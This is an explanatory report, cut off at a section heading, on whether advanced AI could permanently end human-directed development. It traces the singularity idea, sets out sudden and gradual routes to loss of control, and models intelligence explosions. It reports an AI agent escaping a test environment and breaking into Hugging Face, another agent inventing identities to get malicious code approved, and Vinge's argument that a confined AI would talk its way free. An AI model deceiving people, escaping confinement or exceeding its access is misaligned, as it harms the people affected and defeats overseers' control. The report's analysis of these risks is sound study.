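# Could advanced AI cause an irreversible break with human-centred development?

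## What does the claim of an irreversible break say?

Human-centred development is technological and social change that people direct, that depends on their work and consent, and that they judge by how well it serves them. Some researchers and writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that used to need human thought, could end this kind of development, and that nobody could then restore it. Others expect large but more familiar changes, or think the argument fails at an early step. The idea predates any machine that could cause such a break, and it first concerned technology in general.

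### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation with the mathematician, who had done early work on computers, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in human life. Ulam wrote that this acceleration gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in the form people know.

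Later writers have relied on this sentence for more than it can support. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and put no quotation marks around the words, so they are his summary, and he did not mention thinking machines in it. He also wrote that von Neumann was right about most of the political events that led to the Second World War, but was wrong after the war in thinking that a new calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

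In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had the black hole in mind when he gave the term its present use. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He was partly complaining that a science fiction writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview, also excerpted in the dictionary, Vinge explained how his view differed from von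 Neumann's. Both expected a future that nobody could foresee, but Vinge thought this was because technology would produce something smarter than people, and "the creative impetus would not be from us".

Ten years after the column, Vinge made the claim more fully in a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "the human era" would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. By analogy, Vinge argued, machines that tested ideas faster still would have roughly the same advantage over people that people have over animals. He added the British mathematician I.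 J. Good's suggestion that such machines would design better ones, and drew a conclusion he thought Good had avoided, that a machine like that would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge feared this, but he also imagined it going well. He listed human extinction as a possible outcome and wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing the whole thing from a thousand years away. In the magazine text of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that the new era fitted many of humanity's happiest dreams from one angle and looked much like his worst case from another.

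Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, explicitly welcomed such a break. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a coming period of technological change so fast and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply a rate by about a thousand, and he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. In his account, the growth stays finite and only appears to break the continuity of history. People would merge with their machines along the way, in a world "that is still human but that transcends our biological roots". In his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he still gives 2045 as the date by which people will be able to connect their brains to computers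 and multiply their intelligence a millionfold.

Much of the difference between Kurzweil and Vinge comes from what they count as human. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an essay for the magazine *The Futurist*, Kurzweil argued that machine intelligence should still count as human, because a human civilisation produced it and it would be based partly on a copy of the human brain. If so, the rise of machine intelligence would not displace humanity. Without that premise, the essay is much closer to Vinge's view, and it states flatly that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled".

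In May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity stood in the "foothills" of the singularity, and in late July Elon Musk and then Sam Altman of OpenAI said it had arrived. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out that they used the same word for different positions, and that Altman's essay the previous year had described only a "larval version" of AI improving itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a speech on the subject to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Introducing the text in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) called it evident that the world is "in the early stages of the singularity". The scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, objected that none of the executives who made the July announcements had defined the term. He has a point, so it is better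 to drop the word for now and describe what would have to happen.

### Three senses of "human-centred"

Development is human-centred, as this report uses the phrase, when people direct it, when it depends on them, and when it is for their benefit. People direct development when they decide which technologies to build and how to use them, and can change their minds later. Development depends on people when it cannot go ahead without their work and consent, so that they still have leverage when they strike or refuse to enlist. It is for their benefit when its success is judged by their welfare. This is a working definition for sorting the arguments, and neither Vinge nor Kurzweil uses it.

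Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, AI systems could run a country's farms, power stations, laboratories and army, carrying out whatever an elected parliament votes for, while every citizen lives well. People would still direct development and benefit from it, but it would no longer depend on them. If the whole population went on strike, nothing would stop. Parliament would govern because the systems obeyed it, and citizens would have no other means of control if the systems stopped obeying. How long human direction would last under those conditions is one of the main disputes in the subject.

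People give up more than that even in Vinge's happiest ending. For those who chose to remain as they are, the best he could ask for was benign treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", which would leave them comfortable but without any real control.

The claim is still ambiguous about who counts as "people". If a few hundred people used AI to rule everyone else, human beings would in a thin sense still be directing events, but most of humanity would have lost its say. Here "people" means humanity at large, since that is who would lose from such a break.

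### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Shivam notes that writers who use both "AGI" and "singularity" usually treat the first as a milestone on the way to the second.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Vinge distinguished a weak form, a mind of human quality running much faster, from a strong form that thinks better as well as faster. Even the weak form could do a year's thinking in about half a minute if it ran at a million times human speed. But Vinge remarked that a dog's mind running that fast might never arrive at a human insight, and he thought that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak form.

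An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, for instance by searching the web or writing and running programs, whereas a chatbot answers one question and waits for the next. Agents sometimes take steps nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

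Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, including when nobody is checking.

### The claim as a chain

With these terms the claim comes to four conditions, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

1. AI becomes able to do most intellectual work.
2. Progress in AI, or its adoption, outruns people's capacity to adjust.
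3. People lose their directing role.
4. They cannot get it back.

None of the four conditions concerns whether people benefit. All four could be met in a world where people are treated kindly, as in Vinge's best case, so whether the break happens is a separate question from whether it would be a disaster. Most of those who fear the break also believe that people who direct nothing, and whom nobody needs, will not be treated well for long, but that further claim needs its own argument.

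Because the claim is a chain of conditions, its probability is the chance of the first condition, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Someone who gives each of the four conditions a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are met, should give the break about 66 per cent. At 70 per cent each, the figure falls to about 24 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. The method can also make the break look too unlikely, because a person who considers each condition separately may forget that later ones become likelier once earlier ones are met, or that the same condition can be met in several ways.

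There are at least two such routes. In the sudden one, AI systems improve so fast that the first three conditions arrive nearly together. Vinge expected this route. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he spoke of the new era beginning within a month or two, or a day or two. In the gradual route, firms, armies and ministries hand over one task after another because machines do it better or more cheaply, until human decisions make little difference, even though no single system ever escapes human control. Vinge foresaw the beginnings of this too. He expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs, leaving truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He treated this as a symptom of the coming singularity, but it could also be a complete route by itself.

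Some definitions exclude the gradual route. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* requires a change that takes perhaps a decade at most once it has started. A loss of control spread over forty years would fall outside that definition but still meet all four conditions. Evidence for the sudden route would include how much of the work of improving AI is done by the systems themselves in laboratories, while the gradual route would be visible in payrolls and public offices.

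### Where sceptics get off

People who reject the claim often disagree with one another as much as with its defenders, because they reject different conditions.

Some deny that AI will ever do most intellectual work. In 1993 Vinge named the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose as the doubters to answer. Searle held that handling symbols does not give a program any understanding. That could be true of a machine that does an accountant's job, but the first condition requires only that the work gets done. Transpolitica similarly sets machine consciousness aside, arguing that the risks come from new capabilities, whether or not the system feels anything. Penrose's argument does challenge the condition, since he held that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computation can do. His view has become harder to maintain. The newsletter Telling the Future reports OpenAI's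 announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Even if the proof holds up, it would be one result in one field, though it is the field on which Penrose rested his case. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, object to ranking humans and machines on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

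A second group accepts that AI could become very capable but doubts that its development will move too fast for people to manage. In the same article, the technology executive Robert Szczerba grants that AI is advancing unusually fast but finds no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. His judgement concerns the present and leaves open what would happen if AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI.

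Others think that people would keep the directing role even over machines much cleverer than themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed to confine superhuman systems, examine their output and use it safely. Alan Turing, in a 1951 passage that Transpolitica quotes, had instead argued that once machine thinking had started, people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control". Vinge replied to Drexler that a confined system thinking a million times faster than its keepers will eventually come up with helpful advice that also sets it free. He added that rules strict enough to make a system safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the dangerous version. The second reply is stronger because it does not assume that the machine tries to escape. Kurzweil also thinks that people would keep the directing role, but for a different reason.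 He accepts that the change is irreversible but argues that the new directors will be people in another form.

Finally, someone may accept the first three conditions and still expect a recovery through laws, treaties or switching systems off. Vinge thought bans were useless because advances in automation bring such large economic or military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This holds only if someone else can build the technology and no agreement can stop them, and Vinge asserted both points without supporting them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as reported in The Week, raises a different difficulty by comparing AI to a black hole. A person who falls into one notices no change while crossing its event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. If AI is similar, the chance to turn back could run out before anyone saw a reason to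 use it.

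## How would such a break differ from earlier technological revolutions?

Permanence alone would not distinguish an AI-driven break from earlier technological revolutions. Electricity and nuclear weapons also brought changes that were permanent for all practical purposes. Nobody could now abolish electricity or make the world forget how to build a nuclear bomb, but people went on deciding how to use both.

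### Acceleration and discontinuity

The computer scientist Amnon Eden found it hard to tell what critics of the singularity were attacking, because the people who expected one disagreed about its causes, its speed, and whether it would produce machines or altered human beings. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues therefore looked for what all the accounts shared, and proposed to count any account that combined acceleration with discontinuity as an account of a singularity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the idea, splits it into a choice of quantity, a claim that the quantity's growth will speed up, and a claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

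Authors measure acceleration in very different ways. Kurzweil uses the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. The futurist Alvin Toffler used the output of goods and services, which he said in 1970 was doubling every fifteen years in advanced societies, with the doubling time getting shorter. Others count milestones. The astronomer Carl Sagan's list runs from the first cells with a nucleus through vertebrates, mammals and primates to *Homo sapiens*, at shorter and shorter intervals. Milestones are poor evidence of acceleration, because Sagan's list follows human ancestry, and people who trace their own ancestry will probably choose more milestones from the recent past.

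Eden and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument as three premises and a conclusion. The premises are that technological progress has been accelerating for a long time, that there are good reasons to expect the acceleration to last several more decades, and that if it does, the results will be great enough to transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies. The argument concludes that this transformation is likely. Theodore Modis, one of the critics in the volume, disputes the second premise because he holds that progress which seems to accelerate always levels off. The third premise deserves at least as much suspicion. The price of computing fell enormously between the 1960s and the 2010s, but governments, firms and voters were still making the decisions at the end of that period. Growth in a quantity is evidence of a break only if someone also explains how the growth would change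 people's position.

A further problem is that the industrial revolution seems to fit the 2012 definition. Output began to grow faster, and few historians would deny that it was a turning point. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) added superintelligence as a third element, explaining that the earlier version had left it out because it seemed to be implied. This element largely distinguishes a break caused by AI from the industrial revolution, when steam engines outdid human muscle but only people could decide what the engines were for. To show how much a difference in intelligence can matter, Eden cites the researcher Anders Sandberg's remark that a tiny gain in problem-solving and group coordination was enough for humans to leave the other apes far behind. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because the apes, unlike AI developers, did not design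 their successors and had no chance to test them first.

### Machine minds and enhanced people

Eden also says the word covers two different scenarios. In one, software becomes more intelligent than its makers. In the other, people raise their own intelligence by merging with technology, and their descendants overcome disease, ageing and hunger. He describes the machine scenario as often dystopian and the enhancement scenario as usually utopian, and he blames much of the bad temper in the debate on people confusing the two.

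Separating the two scenarios helps because they differ in who would be in charge. Still, the second is less safe for human-centred development than Eden's labels suggest. David Roden, a contributor to the 2012 volume, worries that humanity's moral heritage could disappear after superintelligence of either kind arrives. Randal Koene, who hopes to run copies of human minds on other hardware, expects that such minds may come to hold values that humans find alien. And if only a small group could afford the enhancement, everyone else would live under the direction of beings far cleverer than themselves, much as in the machine scenario.

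### Chaisson's many singularities

The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts nearly everything in Eden's definition but still thinks the singularity is nothing special. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) measures a thing's complexity by its energy rate density, the energy flowing through it each second divided by its mass. Converted from his units, the figure for stars and galaxies is at most about a hundredth of a watt per kilogram. Plants and animals range from about a tenth of a watt to ten watts, modern technological society reaches roughly 300, and jet aircraft roughly 3,000. On his graphs, the figure rises faster in biological evolution than in the physical evolution before it, and fastest in human culture. He finds that the combined curve for society and its machines climbs faster than an exponential, so he does not dispute the acceleration.

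Chaisson writes that a technological singularity "is indeed near", provided the word means an evolutionary milestone. But he counts many such milestones, including the first stars, the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the beginning of language, and he sees no reason to rank the next one above them. His position is closer to the view that discontinuities are common and that this one looks unique only to the species living through it, although Eden reads it as a rejection of discontinuity.

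This is a fair answer to Kurzweil's grander passages. It is a much weaker objection to the claim about human direction, since an event can be minor on the scale of the cosmos and still be final for the creatures concerned, as the extinction of the dinosaurs was.

Chaisson's measure is also a poor guide to whether AI could bring about such a break. By his figures, the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, ran at about 32 watts per kilogram, and a modern laptop runs at about 28. The laptop does roughly the work of the early supercomputers and weighs only a couple of kilograms, yet it scores slightly lower. Chaisson himself says that he is measuring complexity and makes no claim about intelligence. A high score also doesn't mean that a machine directs itself, since a fighter jet scores far above any computer on his list and still goes where someone sends it.

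His more interesting suggestion is that people and machines may coexist, as plants and animals do. He points out that earlier milestones did not end in the dominance of one system over another. But elsewhere in the chapter he writes that most complex systems in the history of the universe have died out, so the history he cites favours neither coexistence nor dominance. Even coexistence would leave open whether people or machines direct development, since gorillas coexist with people but live in parks whose boundaries people draw.

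### Four meanings of discontinuity

Much of the disagreement with Chaisson disappears once people specify which kind of discontinuity they mean. There are at least four kinds, and a person can consistently expect one and reject the others.

The most literal form of such a break is a mathematical asymptote, a date at which a curve goes to infinity. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches one, because a quantity that doubles every ten years is still finite in every year. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the doublings have to get shorter. If the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half and so on, infinitely many fit into twenty years. Some models of growth have this form, but Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes it, is an exponential trend, so his best-known argument does not lead to an asymptote.

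The American writer Henry Adams proposed in 1904 to measure progress by the amount of coal that society burned, and in 1909 he drew history as a curve approaching a vertical line. According to Eden and colleagues, his formulas put the singularity at about 2025. That date has passed, and coal consumption did not become infinite. No physical quantity can, so an asymptote in a model of history can only mark the point where the model stops being true, and it can't be used to predict what happens instead.

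Others mean a limit on prediction. No outside observer can see past the event horizon of a black hole, and Eden and colleagues report that several authors think human affairs have a similar horizon, because people could not follow the thinking of much greater minds. The comparison also suggests that there is no way back, but that is a separate claim. A government could foresee that a policy would be permanent, or be surprised by a change that it later reversed. Earlier revolutions were also hard to foresee. No spinner in 1770 could have described the world of 1870, although people with the same kind of mind made it. If AI differs here, it is because people could not understand the source of the surprises even afterwards.

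The kind of break that matters most for the claim that AI could end human-centred development is a change in who directs events. Eden and colleagues trace the fear of such a change back to the British writer Samuel Butler, who argued around 1870 that machines would evolve into something far superior to human beings. In his novel *Erewhon*, a whole country takes the threat seriously and gives up advanced technology. People could lose control of events without infinitely fast progress or an incomprehensible future. Machines no cleverer than a competent civil servant could take over that role if there were enough of them and everybody relied on them. It is also possible to imagine extremely rapid, baffling progress that a parliament could still stop.

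The last meaning concerns historical continuity and comes from Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history. *History Begins in the Future* (Simon, 2018) contrasts two ways of making sense of change. Since the Enlightenment, Europeans have mostly told history as development, in which something such as humanity or freedom passes through stages and remains recognisably itself. The campaign for women's suffrage can be told this way, but Simon thinks the prospect of machines outsmarting people cannot. He calls it "unprecedented change", meaning that a new subject comes into existence without any earlier condition from which it could have developed. History then becomes a series of such arrivals, each displacing the last. This view resembles Chaisson's long row of singularities, although Simon's argument does not draw on physics.

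Simon's practical objection is that historians make new dangers look old. When people worry about robots, a historian can always point to the automata of the Middle Ages, which makes the worry seem unfounded. In *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, Simon (2017) applies the same objection to the Anthropocene, the proposed age in which human activity alters the whole planet. He sees a contradiction between treating it as an emergency and tracing its deep roots in the past. That goes too far, because a problem that has developed over a long time can still become an emergency, and knowing its history may help people respond.

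Simon's account also has limits. He says he is describing how people in Western societies perceive the future, whether or not it turns out that way. In an extract from a later book, Simon (2020) adds that modern utopias called for gradual effort, whereas today's dystopian prospects involve a sudden event. His idea therefore suits a sudden break. A slow transfer of decisions to machines could also end with people directing nothing, but it would look like ordinary development for most of its course because each stage would grow out of the one before. It is also debatable whether AI lacks a past. Kurzweil would answer that a machine that learned from human writing, in a laboratory that humans built, has as much of a human past as people do.

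### Irreversible changes that left people in charge

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) offers a definition of irreversibility that helps in comparing such a break with earlier revolutions. It uses three criteria from the economist Aviel Verbruggen. A change is irreversible if its effects last a long time, if nobody could undo it except perhaps at enormous cost, and if it creates, damages or destroys something irreplaceable. Because it is very hard to prove that a change is irreversible in theory, the paper calls a change practically irreversible if, once it has happened, no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available to it.

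The third criterion excludes trivial cases. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard as an example of lock-in, where wide use makes it very hard to change course. The layout was patented in 1878 and is still standard, although many think it is a poor one, and it would be expensive to replace. But another layout would do the same job, so QWERTY does not seem to qualify under Verbruggen's test.

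Electricity's effects have lasted more than a century and reach into almost every part of life, and light bulbs and telephones gave people things they had no equivalent for. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that an attempt to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Even so, people choose which power stations to build and whom to connect, and they can close a plant they dislike. The grid also depends on engineers, miners and line workers, who can stop work.

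Nuclear weapons changed much less of daily life, but what they did change was just as hard to undo. Once several states knew how to build them, no great power could plan a war against another in the old way. Governments have since dismantled tens of thousands of warheads, but the knowledge of how to build them remains. People stayed in charge in a weaker sense here, since a handful of leaders decide whether to use the weapons and most of humanity never had a say. This makes nuclear weapons the most uncomfortable of the three precedents, because they show that a technology can remove most people's control over a matter of life and death even if it has no intelligence of its own.

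Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who compares the industrial revolution to a phase transition, after which the old parameters of the economy no longer held. They plot average output and the capacity to make war over four thousand years, and both curves bend sharply upwards only at that point. No single invention caused the change, and no group could have reversed it by smashing machines. Many people who lived through it had little control over what happened to them. But factories needed huge numbers of workers, which gave those workers bargaining power when they organised and went on strike. An AI economy would presumably remove that power, because the technology is meant to do the work without them. This seems the clearest difference from earlier revolutions, and it doesn't depend on growth accelerating without limit or on the future being unknowable.

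Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use these precedents to define three levels of transformative AI. Narrowly transformative AI could cause practically irreversible change in one field, as nuclear weapons did in war. Transformative AI could do so across most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could change the basic measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. None of the levels requires a machine that thinks like a person. Their example of the narrow level is surveillance with existing AI tools, and they suggest that a radical transformation could come from many separate systems that together do most jobs. They also caution that a higher level might arrive without a lower one before it, and so with less warning.

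The levels measure how broad and how large a change is, not who directs it. A radical transformation could make people several times richer and still leave them able to vote out their governments. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that AI surveillance, which they class as narrow, might produce a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Most people would then have permanently lost their say, even if the economy barely changed. An irreversible break could therefore come from a change lower on the scale.

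### The declarations of 2026

These distinctions make it possible to say what Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman were claiming when each said that the singularity was near or had begun. Ziua News' *Elon Musk spune că "singularitatea" AI este deja atinsă* (2026) reports that Musk announced its arrival on X in January, in reply to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that AI had dramatically raised his productivity. Musk later suggested that 2026 might turn out to be the year of the singularity, in reply to an AI researcher astonished by the latest coding tools. In May, Hassabis said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. In July, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August. A few days before that article,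 Musk had repeated his claim and added that AI was already superhuman at many things.

None of this describes an asymptote, because the three men named no quantity and gave no rate. Musk's remark about superhuman ability concerns how capable AI is now. It doesn't show how fast AI is improving, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

Nor do the statements suggest that prediction has reached its limit. The foothills metaphor implies that we can still see what lies ahead, and Musk made a forecast when he named 2026. Axios concludes that the builders of AI increasingly believe the event horizon is behind them, but none of the people it quotes goes that far. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google came closer to a real concern when he wrote that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing". But he was describing the difficulty of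 adapting institutions quickly enough, which is a different problem from being unable to predict what comes next.

Nick Bostrom describes an event horizon that people cross without noticing. If he is right, people living through the change could not check the declarations. But he also gives a reason for doubt that others can check. The Week reports that he sees the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself but says present systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn on the job. He compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day at work.

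The evidence on who directs events is better, and it goes against the declarations. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Gary Marcus argues that society could switch the systems off if it wanted to, and that greed is the main reason it does not. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition depends on what a group could do if it had the will, so by that definition he is right that nothing irreversible has happened. But if competition for profit keeps that will from ever forming, being able to switch the systems off offers less protection than it seems to. The gradual route to a break depends on competition having this effect. Marcus also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people, because they still need them and can still find them.

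However, AI agents have sometimes done things nobody wanted. Axios describes a case disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic agent, during an unusually permissive test, invented identities and tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code. No known harm followed. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter say the break-in at Hugging Face showed a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI, not an emerging superintelligence. That may well be correct, but it is not entirely reassuring, because failures of governance are one way people could lose control of machines that are not superintelligent.

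The occasion for Musk's January announcement counts against a break in historical continuity. He was responding to a man who said that a new tool let him get much more done, and the owners of the first power looms could have said the same. The declarations do illustrate Simon's point about perception, since three of the most influential people in the industry now describe their own work as the start of something unprecedented. Toffler was equally sure in 1970, when he called the move to a knowledge-based economy the second great divide in human history, comparable to the shift from barbarism to civilisation, but people remained in charge afterwards.

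Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Consciousness does not come into any of the four meanings, and whether the rest is made up depends on observations like these:

| Meaning of discontinuity | What would show that it had occurred | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical asymptote | Strictly, nothing could. The nearest sign would be a measured quantity whose doubling time keeps shrinking in proportion over many doublings | Doubling times that stay constant or lengthen |
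| Limit on prediction | Forecasters with good records do no better than chance on questions a year ahead, and experts cannot explain the results afterwards | Forecasts about AI and its effects stay about as accurate as before |
| Change in who directs events | Governments, firms and voters order a system to stop or change course, and the order makes no difference | People halt or redirect an important system against strong commercial or military pressure |
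| Break in historical continuity | AI systems pursue aims of their own on a large scale, and historians cannot account for events by way of human purposes and institutions | The aims of companies, states and users still explain what AI systems do |

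## Could AI research drive its own acceleration?

The sudden route to a break depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It might produce an intelligence explosion, a very large and rapid rise in AI capability. For that to happen, each round of improvement has to make the next one bigger or make it come sooner. A feedback loop alone is not enough. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and progress has been fast but fairly steady.

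### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quotes this argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

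I. J. Good's argument doesn't justify his claim that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He showed that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If the first successor gains 10 points on some scale, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the machines keep improving forever but the total gain stays below 20 points.

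The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in 2010 with the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent cleverer than its designers can design a successor 10 per cent cleverer than itself, the gains do not shrink, and an intelligence explosion follows as long as the generations come quickly enough. Without this premise, someone could accept that machines will surpass people and design their own successors, and still expect their intelligence to level off soon afterwards.

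Chalmers offered little evidence for it. He compared Alan Turing with an average person and argued that a fairly small difference in design ability explained why Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did. Both objections seem right.

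Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed account in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad summarises it, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the quality-weighted effort put into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", Bostrom's term for the difficulty of improving it further. If the machine does the work itself, the effort rises with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, which could still be slow. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that the difficulty falls as the machine improves, so that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve.

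Bostrom supposed that human designers would need 18 months to double a machine's intelligence without its help. With its help, on his figures, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These numbers fit a model in which the designers keep up their original effort while the machine adds its own, which equals theirs at the start. In that model, everything beyond a hundredfold gain happens in about the last eight days.

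Bostrom based his 18-month doubling time partly on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and assumed that roughly constant effort had produced it. Thorstad objects that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the doublings continued only because of enormous increases in money and staff. A machine with twice the transistors also doesn't have twice the intelligence. These objections are hard to fault, and nobody should use Bostrom's 18 months as a forecast. But an intelligence explosion can also happen while improvements get harder to find, if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. More recent models start from this possibility.

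### The growth equation

Most of these models come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r expresses how strongly growth depends on the capability that AI already has. Chalmers's thesis roughly corresponds to an r of 1. Bostrom's falling difficulty corresponds to an r of 2 once the machine does most of the work. Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 1 per year:

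| Exponent | A after 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| r = 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

Someone with noisy data from the first few months could hardly tell the three curves apart. The curves differ in their doubling times. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, so growth is hyperbolic and the curve has an asymptote, here at two years.

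A hyperbola can fit a long stretch of a real process and fail near the end, just as an exponential fits the start of an epidemic. Using one therefore doesn't require believing that growth will become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this. But the curve doesn't show how long the fit will last. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth took the world's population to infinity by 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

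### When the researchers are machines

To find out what r might be, researchers have borrowed a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work when they tackle the same problem at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones are used up. It puts the exponent on A below 1, so progress is slower than exponential if the number of researchers stays constant. Jones argued that past growth was steady and exponential because the number of researchers kept rising.

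Now let AI systems do the research. A becomes the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed stock of compute C, the research workforce is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So r equals 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 only if λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies useful research by 2^λ. But it also uses up ideas, so a given amount of research brings a percentage gain smaller by a factor of 2^β. Growth speeds up only if the first effect is larger than the second. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent with each doubling. If β is 0.8, it falls by about 13 per cent.

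In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. They divide the text those computers can generate in a day by the amount a model generates on a day's worth of research work, and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than present ones. More than twenty people signed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

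Ord points out that this model describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of copies of a system keeps growing but no copy needs to get cleverer. The model also leaves out the slower feedback loops that run through chip factories and the rest of the economy.

The letter r has different meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent, as above. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth, Thomas Houlden and Chan's group use it for the ratio λ/β, or a close variant. The exponent and the ratio pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values otherwise differ. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. From here on, "the ratio" means λ/β. It can be read as the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time researchers double the total work they have put into it.

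### Estimates of the ratio

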